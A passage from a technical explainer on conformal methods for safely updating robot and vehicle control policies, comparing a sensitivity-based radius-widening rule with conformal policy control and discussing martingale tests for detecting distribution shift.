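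Guo and colleagues estimate the margin by randomly reweighting the data many times, so the guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of rounds grows, and does not cover the first few updates. It also applies to each deployment separately. If each deployment had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 did. The method requires a finite set of candidates, independent situations from one fixed distribution, and a fallback policy that the operator knows to be safe. In tests on simple decision problems, question answering and medical claims, it kept risk at the target level.

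### How the assumptions fail

The widening rule needs a correct sensitivity β, which is hard to know. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for it based on how strongly each part of the system can react in one step, but the resulting β grows exponentially with the length of the run. For their car simulation, the formula gives a β of about 190 if the car and pedestrian are assumed to stay at least 0.8 m apart. Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 m/s would then widen the radius by 19 m, although two versions of the same simulated pedestrian can't end up more than 10 m apart.

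They suggest estimating the sensitivity from trial runs at several radii instead, though this somewhat reduces confidence. Trial runs can miss a sudden reaction, for example if pedestrians ignore a car until it reaches a certain speed and then start to run. An estimate that is too low makes the radius too small. If an operator in the drone example had used a κ of 0.3 when the true value was 0.6, the new radius would have been 2.85 m instead of the 4.40 m needed to cover the worst possible reaction.

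Yes/no costs don't suit the rule. A tiny policy change can turn a near miss into a violation, so the cost can jump from 0 to 1 and has no useful sensitivity. The operator needs a graded score, such as distance.

Conformal policy control can handle yes/no costs and doesn't need a sensitivity, but it needs the probability of each action under both policies. As with WATCH's weights, deterministic controllers are the hardest case. Long episodes are also a problem, because capping the probability ratio at 1.1 for each of 100 choices would still allow a whole episode to become almost 14,000 times as likely as before. The theory also assumes that the situations the policy meets don't depend on its earlier actions, which is false within a robot's episode. The operator would therefore have to treat the whole episode as one action and cap its ratio, which brings back the uneven weights of long episodes.

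The main difference between the two approaches is that the widening rule lets pedestrians react to the new policy, up to a known limit, while the cap assumes that they respond to each action as they did before. If pedestrians become less careful around the bolder robot and violations in fast crossings rise from 13% to 20%, the policy with 50% fast crossings has a violation rate of 11.5% instead of the planned 8%. The safe policy's data can't reveal this change in advance. Neither approach allows for changes unrelated to the policy, such as a new school on the route.

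### Where a martingale would still help

*Conformal Policy Control* suggests using conformal martingales to detect a shift in the situations the policy encounters, and cites WATCH. Its main experiments don't test this, and the experiments on safe planning and robust controllers don't include such a monitor either. How well these methods work with a monitor can therefore only be inferred.

The simplest check is to run an ordinary conformal test martingale within each round, between policy updates. The policy is frozen then, so scores should be exchangeable if the surroundings are stable. An alarm would suggest that traffic has changed or that pedestrians are still adapting to the latest policy. In either case, a quantile of the whole round's scores would be a poor basis for the next radius.

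The risk test of Timans and colleagues can check the sensitivity by testing whether at most 10% of runs exceed the widened radius. It can keep its wealth across updates because this limit stays the same. A conformal martingale that runs across updates would raise alarms even when the widening was sufficient, because scores may legitimately change at every update. If the sensitivity was too low and 20% of runs exceeded the radius, the best bet in the risk test would take about 104 runs to reach a wealth of 100. An alarm from the risk test could also result from an unlucky calibration, since each radius has only 95% confidence.

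For the capped policy, the operator can test whether each action still has the same consequences. In the road-crossing example, the test ranks fast crossings only against earlier fast crossings. An update changes how often fast crossings occur but not how dangerous each one is, unless pedestrians react. If the violation rate among them rises from 13% to 20%, the best bet takes about 242 fast crossings to detect the change, or 483 episodes when half of all crossings are fast, and about 17 extra violations happen before then. If the policy chooses when to cross fast based on the traffic, an update also changes the mix of situations among fast crossings, and the test needs weights like those in WATCH.

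Even a long run without an alarm from these tests would not justify a larger update. If every update so far has changed the car's velocity by 0.1 m/s, the data contain no evidence of how pedestrians would react to a change of 1 m/s.
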